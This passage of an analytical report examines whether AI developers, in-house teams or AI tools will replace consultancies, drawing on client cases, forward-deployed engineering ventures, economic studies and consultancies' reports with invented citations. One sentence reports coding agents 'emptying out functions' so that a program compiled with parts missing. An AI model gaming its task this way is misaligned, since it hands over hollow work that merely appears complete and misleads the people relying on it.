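Earlier technologies required specialists partly because people had to learn how to instruct the machine. A company could not set up an SAP system without someone who knew thousands of its settings. An AI model can read the manual, explain the options and write the code that connects two systems when asked in ordinary language. Fraser argues that clients can now configure and customise software themselves, which they used to pay technology firms to do, and that this is the work AI does most reliably. If so, AI would be the first major business technology that helps its buyers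 install it.

Sumner gave his instructions in English, but much of their value came from what he knew. He had to recognise that agents were emptying out functions, work out which rule would stop them, and judge when the tests were good enough to trust. Someone without that knowledge could have typed the same opening request and accepted a program that compiled but had parts missing. The programmer Willison (2026) called the project an "extremely sophisticated" piece of engineering with agents.

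Using AI may require less skill as developers build more of that skill into their products. Sumner used a feature of Anthropic's coding tool that organises many agents into repeated rounds of writing and review, and says he would otherwise have had to build this system himself. Clients who start today get it ready-made. Knowledge of a client's own business is harder to build into a product, but some of the client's employees already have it, and AI lets them act on it without first explaining it to a consultant. For small, local projects, this may be the most promising part of the argument.

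However, even OpenAI hired KPMG for a larger project, an internal platform for managing its supply chain, according to *KPMG and OpenAI bet the future of software is ‘headless’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI would have had little reason to hire a consultancy if skill with AI were all that a client needed. It may have lacked people who knew about supply chains, or had better uses for its engineers. The contract is weaker evidence of need than an ordinary purchase, though, because it was also useful as advertising for KPMG, which now intends to sell similar systems to other companies.

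### Clients that have cut back

The argument would be stronger if many clients had already replaced consultancies with AI. The Irish Times has the best collection of cases, but some involve AI much more clearly than others.

| Client | What changed | Strength as evidence of replacement by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol Myers Squibb, drugmaker | Its technology chief says contracts for outside firms to monitor cyber security are "going away" because AI does much of the monitoring | Fairly strong: a named executive describes a specific service and gives AI as the cause, but no amounts |
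| Commerzbank, bank | AI prepares analyses of old software that outside suppliers used to spend months on | Fairly strong for this task; the wider savings on consultants are mostly a plan |
| SharkNinja, appliance maker | Its chief executive says it is "definitely spending less with consultants" and finishes projects much faster with AI | Moderate: a clear statement without figures |
| Bayer, drugmaker | It wants significantly fewer consultants on each deployment of its new system | Weak so far: a goal for a programme that is only half finished |
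| Illumina, gene-sequencing company | It attempts more projects before calling in large consultancies | Weak: it does not mention any cancelled contract |
| UniCredit and Société Générale, banks | Spending on external consultants fell by 24 per cent at UniCredit in the first half of 2026, and by 9 per cent at Société Générale | Weak: good figures, but no stated cause |

None of the cases has both figures and a clear link to AI. Banks cut consulting budgets for many reasons, including the end of a big project. Counting UniCredit's 24 per cent cut as replacement by AI would require knowing which work stopped and who or what does it now.

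The Bristol Myers Squibb case is probably the best example, and it involves a managed service. Monitoring is continuous and repetitive, and the company can tell fairly easily whether AI is doing it. If AI replaces contracts like this one more readily than advice, it threatens a larger share of the industry's revenue than the talk of AI-written market studies suggests.

These examples all come from one newspaper investigation into clients that want to spend less, which was less likely to include clients that are happy with their consultants. Source Global Research still expects spending on technology consultants to grow by 8 per cent in 2026, so replacement on this scale is too small to show up in the total.

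SharkNinja still had some outside help. Besides its project using Palantir's technology, it has Amazon Web Services building a tool to analyse its media spending.

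## The case that AI developers and in-house teams will do the work instead

SharkNinja went to its technology supplier, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for help that a consultancy might once have provided. Some people in the industry expect many clients to do the same. They accept that companies need skilled people to adopt AI, but think those people will work for the suppliers or the clients themselves. Consultancies would then lose the work even if it took as many people as before.

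### What a forward-deployed engineer does

A forward-deployed engineer works for a technology supplier but spends the project inside a client's organisation, building and installing a system. Palantir, whose technology SharkNinja also used, originated the approach well over a decade ago, according to Quartz (2026).

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes a network of doctors' practices where clinicians lose hours each day to paperwork, such as asking insurers to approve treatments in advance. The engineers first choose a process to work on. OpenAI (2026) describes a short study of where AI would be most valuable, after which the client's leaders and operating teams help pick a few processes to start with. In the medical example, they might pick insurance approvals.

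The engineers then learn from the clinicians and IT staff how the work is done, and build a tool that fits into it. Here that would mean connecting the model to patient records, deciding which requests a doctor must check, and testing the model's drafts on old cases. Once the tool is reliable enough, the staff start using it for real requests.

The last step is to hand the system over. Amazon says a client's engineers first watch Amazon's engineers, then build alongside them, and finally run the system alone. Amazon leaves them operating instructions, documentation and a "knowledge graph", a map of the client's data that AI agents can consult. CIO Dive reports that AWS sends five or six engineers at first and wants AI agents to keep running in the business afterwards. OpenAI's teams have one to five engineers and stay for months to years, according to 赵 (Zhao) in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*,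 a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

Amazon contrasts this work with traditional consulting, which it says "assesses, recommends" and treats each project separately. That description fits much strategy advice but not systems integration, so the work is less new than Amazon suggests.

A bigger difference is how the supplier makes money. AWS charges fixed prices based on outcomes instead of billing by the hour, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). It can accept a project taking extra hours because a client that runs its new system on AWS keeps paying for computing power after the engineers leave. An AI developer similarly earns money whenever the client uses its model. Either could break even on the engineers' work and still profit from the project, whereas a consultancy has to profit from the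 work itself.

Suppliers can also change the product. Arnaud Fournier, chief technology officer of OpenAI's deployment business, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth* that when engineers find a model reads documents badly, OpenAI's researchers collect data and improve the model. OpenAI wrote a tool called Swarm because clients needed to coordinate several AI agents, and later developed it into a standard kit for building agents. A consultancy that noticed the same problems could only work around them or complain to OpenAI.

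### The new ventures

OpenAI launched its Deployment Company on 11 May 2026 and has majority ownership and control. Outside partners, led by the private equity firm TPG, supplied much of the initial investment of more than $4 billion. The company was valued at $14 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). At the launch, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, which had about 150 engineers and deployment specialists and had worked for Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. In July the Deployment Company also agreed to buy Northslope, which would bring its number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Zhao reports that the Deployment Company was still choosing its first customers after that deal, so its track record is mostly that of the firms it bought.

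Anthropic announced a similar venture a week before OpenAI did, with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Fortune (2026) puts the committed capital at about $1.5 billion. In July the partners named it Ode with Anthropic. Its core is Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May, and engineers from Anthropic, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026). Ode had roughly 160 engineers by August, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Parekh's *AI: Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (2026). It bought another small firm that month, according to Millward's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (2026). In October Anthropic agreed to form a European counterpart with Hg, a London private equity firm, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Hg Form Company to Embed AI Engineers in European Enterprises* (2026).

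OpenAI calls Tomoro a "consulting and engineering firm". So AI developers are partly replacing consultancies by buying small ones, which suggests that the necessary skills also exist outside AI laboratories.

The investors also bring potential clients. OpenAI says its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A private equity firm that owns a chain of clinics and a stake in an AI services company has a reason to introduce the two, and it can put more pressure on the clinics' managers than a consultant making a sales call. But Ode intends to sell far beyond its investors' companies.

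AWS has put $1 billion into its unit, whose clients include Southwest Airlines and the National Football League. Microsoft announced the largest workforce, committing $2.5 billion and 6,000 industry and engineering experts to a business called Microsoft Frontier Company. But most of the staff already worked at Microsoft, according to Tolomia (2026). The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that the unit looks like a revamp of the company's existing consulting services, and that it is unclear whether the $2.5 billion is new money. Microsoft has sold this kind of help for years without displacing consultancies.

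### BBVA's credit-risk tool

An in-house team at BBVA, a Spanish bank, had spent months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk, but the tool's accuracy was below 60 per cent. An OpenAI engineer then showed the team a different way to build it, which included having AI agents check the output of other agents. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent, so the share of wrong results fell by more than half.

Fournier describes what seems to be the same project. BBVA had asked for help with writing credit documents, a task it did once a year for each borrower. OpenAI suggested that the bank assess the risk continuously instead, so that it could see at once which loans were exposed if a war broke out. Consultants say their most valuable skill is noticing when a client has asked the wrong question, but here, at least by OpenAI's account, a software supplier did so.

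The figures come from the client and the supplier, who both gain if the project looks successful. BBVA is also an investor in the Deployment Company, as American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI* reports. It is unclear what the bank counts as accurate. A tool that is wrong one time in five could still save a credit analyst a lot of reading, but letting it approve loans would be reckless.

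The engineer may not deserve all the credit either. Fournier says the BBVA system improved sharply between OpenAI's GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5, partly because engineers had reported the earlier model's weaknesses. The bank's team might have made some of the same progress by waiting for the newer model, and a good engineer from Capgemini might also have suggested the checking agents. Still, the case shows fairly well that a capable in-house team can get stuck, and that it may need very few outsiders to start making progress again.

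### Neutrality, industry knowledge and scale

Consultancies have three main replies to these arguments, and the first is that they are neutral between suppliers. Suppose a manufacturer wants AI to read its invoices, and a cheap model from a Chinese developer would do the job as well as OpenAI's. The Deployment Company's engineers connect OpenAI's models to clients' systems, so they have little reason to mention the cheaper model. They have even less reason to suggest that the manufacturer fix its invoice procedure without using AI. Fournier says his team tells customers when they are paying for more computing than a task needs, but customers who follow that advice still use OpenAI. A system built closely around one supplier's tools may also be expensive to move to another supplier later.

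This is a good argument against letting a supplier decide what to buy, but a weaker one for hiring consultancies, because they have commercial ties of their own. McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini are investors in the Deployment Company, and Accenture earns most of its revenue from work involving ten technology partners. A consultancy that works with both OpenAI and Anthropic can at least compare them, and it loses less than either would if the client picks the other developer. But a client that wants a disinterested opinion would do better to ask its own staff.

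The second reply is that consultancies know the client's industry and can deal with its executives. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, told the Wall Street Journal that AI laboratories are technically strong but lack direct access to boards and top executives, and cannot discuss business change in depth. Vikas Taneja, BCG's head of partnerships, said that consultants' main advantage is in broader organisational problems, such as managing change. OpenAI replied that it regularly talks to boards about their AI strategy.

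Anthropic's answer is to get the industry knowledge from the client. In its example, the clinicians know which tasks take up their time and what good care requires, and the engineers build the tool around that knowledge. This seems realistic for a tool that one department will use. It would work less well for a merger of two hospital groups, where the people with the knowledge disagree about what should happen and the engineers have no special authority to settle the dispute.

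The third reply, and for now the strongest, is that Ode and the Deployment Company are far smaller than the largest consultancies. Ode's 160 engineers, in teams of five, could work on 32 projects at once. Accenture has about 814,000 employees. If the Deployment Company had 500 engineers and each brought in $1 million a year, a high figure, its revenue would be $500 million, less than 1 per cent of Accenture's.

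The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Many of Accenture's employees check invoices or maintain old systems, and the new ventures aren't trying to hire people for that. If AI lets a few engineers do work that once took a large team, as it did for Bun, headcount is also a poor measure of what a firm can deliver. But engineers still have to sit with the clinicians, and each can only be in one clinic at a time. The ventures are finding it hard to grow. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that private equity firms and AI laboratories were still working out how to hire enough engineers and charge for them.

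### Developers that compete with their partners

The developers evidently agree that they cannot do all the work, because they are also paying consultancies to do it. In February, three months before it launched the Deployment Company, OpenAI formed partnerships with BCG, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini to promote Frontier, its platform for AI agents (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*). It has since set up a wider partner network, in which it is investing $150 million, and aims to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026. It says it needs partners with industry expertise, customer relationships and the capacity to deliver projects around the world, which are much the same advantages that consultancies claim.

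OpenAI would be unlikely to aim to certify 300,000 consultants if it planned to make consultancies redundant soon. That number is also far larger than the few hundred engineers at the Deployment Company. But certified consultants may not have AI projects to work on, and training other firms' employees costs OpenAI much less than hiring its own.

Anthropic divides the market by size. It says systems integrators lead the work for the world's largest companies, and it names Accenture, Deloitte and PwC among its partners. Ode serves mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to do the work themselves. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said demand for its model was growing faster than any single way of delivering it could handle. As long as that is true, Ode can grow without taking many clients from Accenture. However, Fortune describes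 Ode as a direct competitor of the largest consultancies, and Anthropic could change its policy of dividing the market by size.

How OpenAI divides work with consultancies is less clear. When The Decoder asked where its engineers' work ends and the consultancies' begins, Fournier said that consultancies struggle to keep up with the technology and that OpenAI's engineers help them. The interviewer came away without a clear answer, and the two groups may compete for the same projects.

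Axios offers two explanations for why McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini would invest in the Deployment Company. They may want an early view of OpenAI's plans that they can pass on to clients, or OpenAI may have persuaded them to help fund their own replacement. Both could be true. The stake is also a sensible hedge, since a consultancy that loses projects to the company would recover a little of the money as a shareholder, though not the work for its junior staff.

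AI developers and consultancies are also becoming less distinct. AWS now trains and accredits teams of forward-deployed engineers inside consultancies, according to Pinapala's *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*. Smaller consultancies may also benefit from these programmes. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partner network, says in CRN's *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners* that firms of 100 to 150 people that work only on AI have as much of a place in the network as large ones. If she is right, a client that wants outside help with AI has less need to hire a firm with hundreds of thousands of staff.

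### Keeping the work in-house

An in-house team avoids several of these problems. It has no model to sell and no next project to win. It already knows the business, and it is still there when the system breaks or a better model comes out. Commerzbank's belief that it keeps a competitive edge by doing more itself also counts against hiring a supplier's engineers, who take what they learn about product weaknesses back to a company that sells to every other bank. (Fournier says OpenAI does not train its models on customers' data unless they ask it to.)

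AI also lets more employees build their own tools. OpenAI reports that staff at the bank BBVA created more than 2,900 custom GPTs in five months. These are versions of ChatGPT that employees set up with written instructions and documents, without programming. One gathers information for credit-risk analysts, and OpenAI says that some cut work from weeks to hours. Hiring a consultancy to build such small tools would make little sense, because explaining each one would take longer than making it.

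But the number of tools is weak evidence of how many people use them. A custom GPT is also much easier to build than the credit-risk system that BBVA's specialists got stuck on. The bank had thousands of its own tools and still wanted an engineer from OpenAI. It apparently bought a method. Fran Martínez López, the executive in charge of changing the bank's risk department, said the engineers showed his team how such a system should be built. A team that has learned this should need less help with the next system.

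Some large clients are attempting much more ambitious systems. OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026) describes a conversational assistant at Itaú, a Brazilian bank, that reached about 300,000 customers in its first phase. Itaú wants to offer it to all its customers by the end of 2026 and has a separate platform for controlling how it uses AI. This is a supplier's advertisement, so it is weak evidence of how much the bank did without outside help, but it suggests that Itaú treats AI as a permanent part of its business, which favours a permanent team.

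Most organisations lack the resources of a large bank. Hellman & Friedman say that engineers of the kind Ode employs have been out of reach for most companies, and although this is a sales pitch, it is probably true. If ventures with billions of dollars struggle to hire enough of these engineers, a regional hospital will struggle more. The hospital could recruit one or two good engineers and let AI do most of the coding, but it would then depend on those engineers staying.

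The most plausible arrangement for many clients is therefore a small permanent team that calls in a few specialists when it gets stuck. AWS designs its projects for this and promises to leave clients "self-sufficient". Those clients would no longer depend on consultants, but they would still depend on Amazon, because the knowledge graph and the finished agents stay in their AWS accounts.

This would be uncomfortable for the large consultancies, because the biggest clients can best afford their own teams and Ode was set up to serve the mid-sized ones. Consultancies would be left with the rare, enormous projects and any work the developers consider too dull or labour-intensive.

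### How many people, and for how long

The ventures are good evidence that AI developers think clients need skilled people now. Fournier told the Wall Street Journal that the gap between what models can do and what people use them for has never been wider.

It is much harder to infer how many people clients will need. The four largest commitments, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS and their investors, add up to about $9 billion, some of which may not be new. That is less than 1 per cent of what clients will spend on IT services in 2026 alone, on either of Gartner's forecasts. Peter McGoohan, a partner at TPG, thinks the market for AI services will eventually be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but TPG led the investment in the Deployment Company and would profit if he is right. AWS's teams have five or six engineers and OpenAI's have no more than five, which suggests that the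 work may not take many people, whoever employs them.

Suppliers are also trying to shorten the work. Amazon claims that its method cuts deployments from months to days, though it describes the NFL's project as taking weeks. OpenAI says it wants to find the solutions that work best and apply them to more organisations. Swarm is an example of how a problem that engineers meet at clients can become a product feature, which should leave the next client with less to build. But Palantir's approach is more than a decade old, and competitors are copying it now even though software is easier to write than ever. New models may keep creating new things to install faster than suppliers can turn the old ones into products.

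Nobody has much data yet on whether clients can manage after the engineers leave. Fournier admits that many of the systems now going into use began only six to twelve months ago, and that he has no formula for calculating their returns. Clients therefore don't know how long they will have to keep paying for help.

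## What clients get from consultants: knowledge, staff or cover

People who disagree about the future of consultancies often assume different reasons for hiring consultants. A client may want knowledge it lacks, such as how other hospitals schedule their operating theatres. It may want staff, because its own people know what to do but have no time to do it. Or it may want cover, meaning a respected outsider's approval that makes a decision easier to defend. Cover combines what Moshtagi and Kapoor call credibility and accountability.

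Generative AI competes most directly with consultants as a source of knowledge. It can also do some of the work for which clients would otherwise bring in extra staff. It is a poor substitute when clients want cover for a decision, because a board that doubts a director's plan has little reason to trust the plan more when output from the director's own chatbot supports it.

### Why companies don't just employ the experts

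A company that needs expertise could employ experts instead of hiring consultants. *Transaction Cost Theory and Management Consulting* (Canbäck, 1998) explains why it often doesn't, using an idea that the economist Ronald Coase published in 1937. Coase argued that companies do some work themselves and buy the rest because both choices have costs on top of the work itself. A company that buys has to find out the going price, negotiate a contract and deal with anything the contract didn't cover. A company that does the work itself has to administer it, will sometimes put people on the wrong tasks, and may find that employees lose motivation in a large bureaucracy. Economists call these extra costs transaction costs. The company should choose the option with the lower total cost, including the work itself.

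Whether consultants are cheaper than employees depends largely on how often the company needs the work. Suppose a team of five specialists costs €750,000 a year to employ. A consultancy charges €600,000 for each six-month project, and the company spends another €50,000 worth of staff time choosing and supervising it. Over three years, the in-house team costs €2.25 million, however little work it has. The consultancy is cheaper if the company needs three projects in that time (€1.95 million) and more expensive if it needs four (€2.6 million).

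Uncertainty also favours using employees over consultants, since no contract can cover every surprise. Work that requires knowledge of a particular client does too. Once a consultant has spent a year learning how an insurer's departments operate, the insurer can't easily replace her, and she can't use most of what she learned elsewhere. Either side can then press the other for better terms. Canbäck considers this the most important obstacle to using outsiders and thinks it helps explain why Japanese companies, with their lifetime employees, hired so few consultants.

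But he also lists advantages of outsiders. They have no stake in the quarrels between a client's departments, they have seen the same problem at other companies, and they work in smaller firms that can reward good work more directly. Consultancies are also simple to hire because their projects are short and easy to end.

The argument from experience is the most convincing of these. The argument about smaller firms looks dated now that Accenture has more employees than almost any of its clients. Consultants do have a stake, because the executive who hired them may hire them again. Canbäck replies that consultants rarely give in to that executive's wishes, but he relies on one study from 1985.

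Forecasts that clients would take consulting work in-house have failed before. In 1979, after interviewing more than 200 internal consultants, Kelley predicted that companies would soon do most of their own consulting. By Canbäck's estimate, the consulting industry grew from about $2 billion in 1980 to around $35 billion in 1997. Canbäck wrote that artificial intelligence seemed unlikely to change this trend any time soon, and his prediction held for about 25 years.

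AI changes this calculation for both clients and consultancies. If two specialists with AI can do the work of five, the in-house team in the example would cost €900,000 over three years. If a consultancy still charged €600,000 per project, it would cost more than the in-house team once the company had two projects. But if the consultancy also cut its fee by 60 per cent, to €240,000, the company would again need four projects to justify an in-house team. Whether AI favours in-house work therefore depends largely on whether consultancies pass on their savings.

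AI also helps consultants learn about a client faster, by reading thousands of its documents, and helps the client learn faster what other companies do. The client probably gains more, because other companies' methods are often public, while much of the client's own knowledge isn't written down.

### Belgian companies before and after hiring consultants

Canbäck's theory explains why a company might hire consultants, but not whether the company is better off afterwards. Researchers long lacked the data to find out, because consultancies keep their client lists secret. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) uses Belgian tax records instead. Companies in Belgium that charge value-added tax must report how much they sold to each business customer each year, so the records show who paid which consultancy.

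The three economists followed payments to the ten largest strategy and management consultancies from 2002 to 2023. They excluded clients in finance and government, as well as the Big Four, which earn most of their money from audit, accounting and tax work. Large companies do most of the hiring. The median client had about 90 full-time employees, compared with two to three at companies that never hired any of the ten. Very profitable and very unprofitable companies hired consultants more often than those in between.

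To measure the effects of hiring consultants, Bijnens and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in spending. They counted a "consulting event" when a company paid the ten firms at least €50,000 in a year and at least three times its average over the previous three years. Using only each company's first event, they found 313 companies, of which 296 had complete records for the four years before and after. These clients spent about €600,000 on average in the year of the event, or 3 per cent of their wage bill.

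The comparison companies never bought anything from the ten consultancies. Within each sector and year, a statistical procedure gave some of them more weight than others, so that their weighted average followed the same path as the clients in the years before the event. The estimated effect is the gap that opened up afterwards:

effect = clients' change after the event − comparison companies' change over the same years

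If value added per worker had risen by 8 per cent at the clients and 4.4 per cent at the comparison companies, for example, the estimate would be 3.6 per cent. Value added is a company's sales revenue minus what it pays for materials and services.

| Outcome, averaged over the event year and the next four | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | Up 3.6% |
| Revenue per worker | Up 5.8% |
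| Average wage | Up 2.7% |
| Number of employees | Down about 2.5%, not statistically significant |
| Total revenue and value added | Up about 1%, not statistically significant |
| Profit margin | No clear change |
| Workers' share of value added | No clear change |
| Dismissals | Small increase |
| Share of hours worked by agency staff | Decrease |

Productivity gains grew over the period, which would make sense if reorganising is disruptive at first. They were larger at companies that had been smaller or less productive. But the main estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from barely above zero to about 7 per cent. It is also unclear whether the owners got their money back, since profit margins did not clearly rise. Bijnens and colleagues chose not to calculate a return on the fees.

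They also warn that the estimates may partly reflect which companies hire consultants, and when. For example, a manufacturer's new chief executive, determined to reorganise the company, might hire consultants in her first year, and productivity might rise over the next four years. A comparison company with the same past record but no new chief executive might not improve. The whole difference would then be counted as the consultants' effect, even if she would have made the same changes without them. Researchers usually test for this problem by checking whether the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, but that doesn't help here because the weights were chosen to make the paths similar.

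The method needs four years of records on either side of each event, so all the events must fall between 2006 and 2019, before generative AI was in wide use. They also concern strategy advice, a small part of what consultancies sell. The results are decent evidence that ordinary strategy projects were not a waste of money for the typical client, but they cannot show what a client would gain today by giving the same questions to an AI model.

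### The trials in Mexico and India

Randomised trials avoid the selection problem because chance decides who gets a consultant. *The impact of consulting services on small and medium enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) found that, in a trial with 432 small and medium-sized Mexican businesses, access to consultants raised productivity and return on assets within a year. Several years later, the businesses that had been offered consultants also employed many more people. Bijnens and colleagues put the productivity gain at about 27 per cent in Mexico and at 17 per cent in an earlier trial by Bloom and colleagues in Indian manufacturing plants.

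Both estimates are several times the Belgian one, although the three studies measure productivity differently. Bijnens and colleagues suggest that Belgian companies were already well managed, so consultants found fewer easy improvements.

The trials are the best evidence that consultants can supply valuable knowledge. A small business has no large board to persuade and rarely needs a famous name to justify a decision, so cover can't explain much of the gain. The results are less encouraging for consultancies if much of the benefit came from basic management methods that the owners didn't know, because an AI model can now explain those methods for almost nothing. But it may not get the owner to use them. Bruhn and colleagues found that businesses improved in very different ways, which suggests that somebody had to work out what each one needed.

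### Do consultants justify decisions and create dependence?

Critics suspect that many clients pay consultants for something other than knowledge. Mazzucato and Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that consultancies lend authority to what executives already want to do, and that organisations which keep handing work to consultants lose the ability to do it themselves. Clients that have lost this ability need consultants all the time, whereas those seeking approval need them only for controversial decisions.

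Bijnens and colleagues asked 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants whether consultants mainly help managers push through tough decisions the managers already want to make. 64 per cent of the academics agreed, as did 52 per cent of the consultants. The sample is small, but the consultants had a reason to disagree. One wrote that clients use the help to reach conclusions faster and "sell them more convincingly to stakeholders".

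The Belgian results count most strongly against the harsher accusation that consultants help owners and managers take money from workers. About 45 per cent of the academics believed this, compared with 10 per cent of the consultants. Average wages rose after firms hired consultants, and workers' share of value added did not fall. But Belgian executives usually receive their pay through companies of their own, so the wage figures would miss any money that moved from workers to executives.

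The results are much weaker evidence on whether consultants supply approval or knowledge, because productivity could rise either way. If the new chief executive has a good plan and her sales directors are blocking it, a consultancy that tells the board nothing new can still raise productivity by getting the plan through. Cover may then be worth paying for. Cover is harmful when the plan is bad, and the Belgian averages don't distinguish good plans from bad ones.

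Clients' dependence on consultants is easier to test. One year after the event, fewer than 40 per cent of the Belgian clients were still buying from any of the ten consultancies, and a year later only about 20 per cent were. The share of managers in the clients' workforce rose slightly, if at all. Most of these clients evidently did without strategy consultants once the project ended.

But the study leaves out the clients for whom dependence is most plausible. Bijnens and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in spending, so they dropped a few very large clients, many of them quasi-public, that buy consulting continuously. They also excluded government departments, which are central to Mazzucato and Collington's case, and did not count payments to the Big Four or IT services firms. A company that has paid an outside firm for ten years to process its invoices may well have nobody left who could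 do it. The Belgian results are therefore good evidence against the complaint about short strategy projects, but not against the complaint about managed services or long public contracts.

### Deloitte's refund in Australia

A consultancy's approval is worth more if the consultancy has something to lose by being wrong. AI has produced some unusually clear tests of whether it does, because it is much easier to prove that a source was invented than that advice was bad.

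In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department published the report in mid-2025. That August the Australian Financial Review reported that academics suspected Deloitte had used AI. The report's errors included references to research papers that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025). A deputy secretary at the department emailed Deloitte asking for an explanation by the end of the day.

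Deloitte corrected the report and refunded just over A$97,000, about 22 per cent of the contract's original value, according to CFO Dive. The department said the substance of the review still stood. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" but did not mention AI.

The case embarrassed Deloitte, although the amount was trivial for the firm. It also reflects badly on the client department, which published the independent review it had paid for without noticing that some of the sources did not exist. This suggests that officials either did not check the references or assumed that Deloitte had.

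### Later cases

A month after the refund, journalists found at least four nonexistent citations in a health service staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte's Canadian firm had charged C$1.6 million for the plan, which is 526 pages long according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. Deloitte acknowledged the errors but said it "firmly stands behind the recommendations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The health department also defended the plan, saying that its lasting value was in a model for forecasting staff numbers, which the false citations did not affect.

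If the forecasts are sound, the province got the knowledge it paid for and lost only some of the cover. Internal emails suggest that officials knew about this loss. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) reports that they circulated a draft reply to the press and described it as approved by Deloitte, which then asked for a small change. The minister discarded that draft and wrote her own. The government says that it consulted Deloitte only about the timing of a review.

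Most of the cases in 2026 involve reports that consultancies published to advertise themselves:

- EY's Canadian firm withdrew a study of fraud in loyalty schemes. Raconteur reports that 16 of its 27 citations were to sources that did not exist. EY said that it had not written the study for a client.
- KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what it said about them, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. Only 5 of its 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.
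- PwC's Middle East firm had false citations in four public reports, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*.
- Accenture faced an accusation in November of publishing a paper with as many as 15 invented citations and case studies, as Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reports.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found the problems at EY, KPMG and PwC. It profits from the publicity, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, and UBS is presumably a reliable source on its own use of AI.

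These cases show that several of the best-known consultancies have put their names on work that nobody had checked properly. This weakens their main argument for why clients still need them, which is that their people check AI's output. The cases don't show how often consultancies make such mistakes in work for clients. Marketing papers may get less checking than a client's report, but confidential reports to company boards never reach the academics and journalists who caught Deloitte, so similar errors there could easily go unnoticed.

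### What a consultancy is liable for

How much a consultancy must pay for a mistake depends largely on its contract, and most contracts are private. In English law, the usual starting point is the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, which requires a business that supplies a service to use reasonable care and skill. This duty covers the consultancy's work rather than the results of its advice, so a client whose new product fails cannot recover its losses merely because it relied on the consultancy's strategy report.

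A consultant that cited an invented court judgment would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. But to win substantial damages, the client would also have to show that the mistake caused it a loss. That would be difficult in a case like the Australian one, where the client said that the corrections did not change the report's substance.

The damages a client can recover are also limited. Deloitte states on its Australian letterhead that a scheme under professional standards legislation limits its liability. Such schemes cap the damages that members of a profession have to pay, and a consultancy can negotiate a further cap in the contract.

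Professional regulators may be of little help. In Newfoundland, a resident complained about the staffing plan to the body that oversees accountants, which first agreed to investigate and then found that it had no power to. Brake reports that this was because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the regulator, and not with Deloitte LLP, the accountancy firm that is. The plan carried only the name "Deloitte" until a mark on its last page, so the client got the reputation of a regulated profession for work that the regulator could not investigate.

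Newfoundland has since changed its contracts. Suppliers must declare every intended use of AI before they can win work, and the province may audit, change or refuse that use, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. The province may also tell a supplier to switch off AI functions in what it delivers. These terms should make mistakes easier to catch, but declaring the use of AI does not make a supplier pay more for its mistakes. A client that wants accountability could write a refund for false sources into the contract, or hold back part of the fee until an independent reviewer has checked the work.

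So far, hiring a consultancy seems to give clients only modest legal protection. That is still more than they can expect from asking an AI model directly, because they then have no adviser from whom to demand a refund.

### What each motive means for demand once AI is cheap

Demand for general knowledge should fall the most, since clients can already get much of it from a model. They may also suspect that a consultancy would just ask a model too. In a survey of its members, Britain's Management Consultancies Association found that 76 per cent use AI for research and gathering information. Its chief executive, Tamzen Isaacson, told Raconteur that clients will still want experienced specialists to help with complex problems. She speaks for the industry, but she is probably right about knowledge that consultants have gained in confidential work and that public models lack, such as why the last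 three insurers to replace their claims systems ran late.

AI may also bring knowledge to companies that never hired consultants. The Belgian and Mexican results suggest that small and unproductive companies would gain the most from better management, and few of them could pay €600,000 for a project. If they turn to AI, consultancies lose no business, because these companies were not clients.

Clients should also need fewer hours of work from temporary staff. One consultant in the Belgian survey said much of the value of outsiders comes from their working on a project full-time while the client's employees run the business. AI can free up some of those employees' time. A finance team that used to need six extra analysts to prepare for a merger might now need one, or none. Clients will still need outside staff for work that has to happen in person and all at once, such as training the staff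 of 200 shops in the same month.

Demand for cover should hold up best, but it may not support an industry as large as today's. Approval takes only a few senior people with good reputations, while consultancies make much of their profit on large teams of juniors. Those senior people don't necessarily need a large firm behind them either. A respected retired chief executive using an AI model could review a merger plan for a fraction of McKinsey's fee, and some boards might find her more credible.

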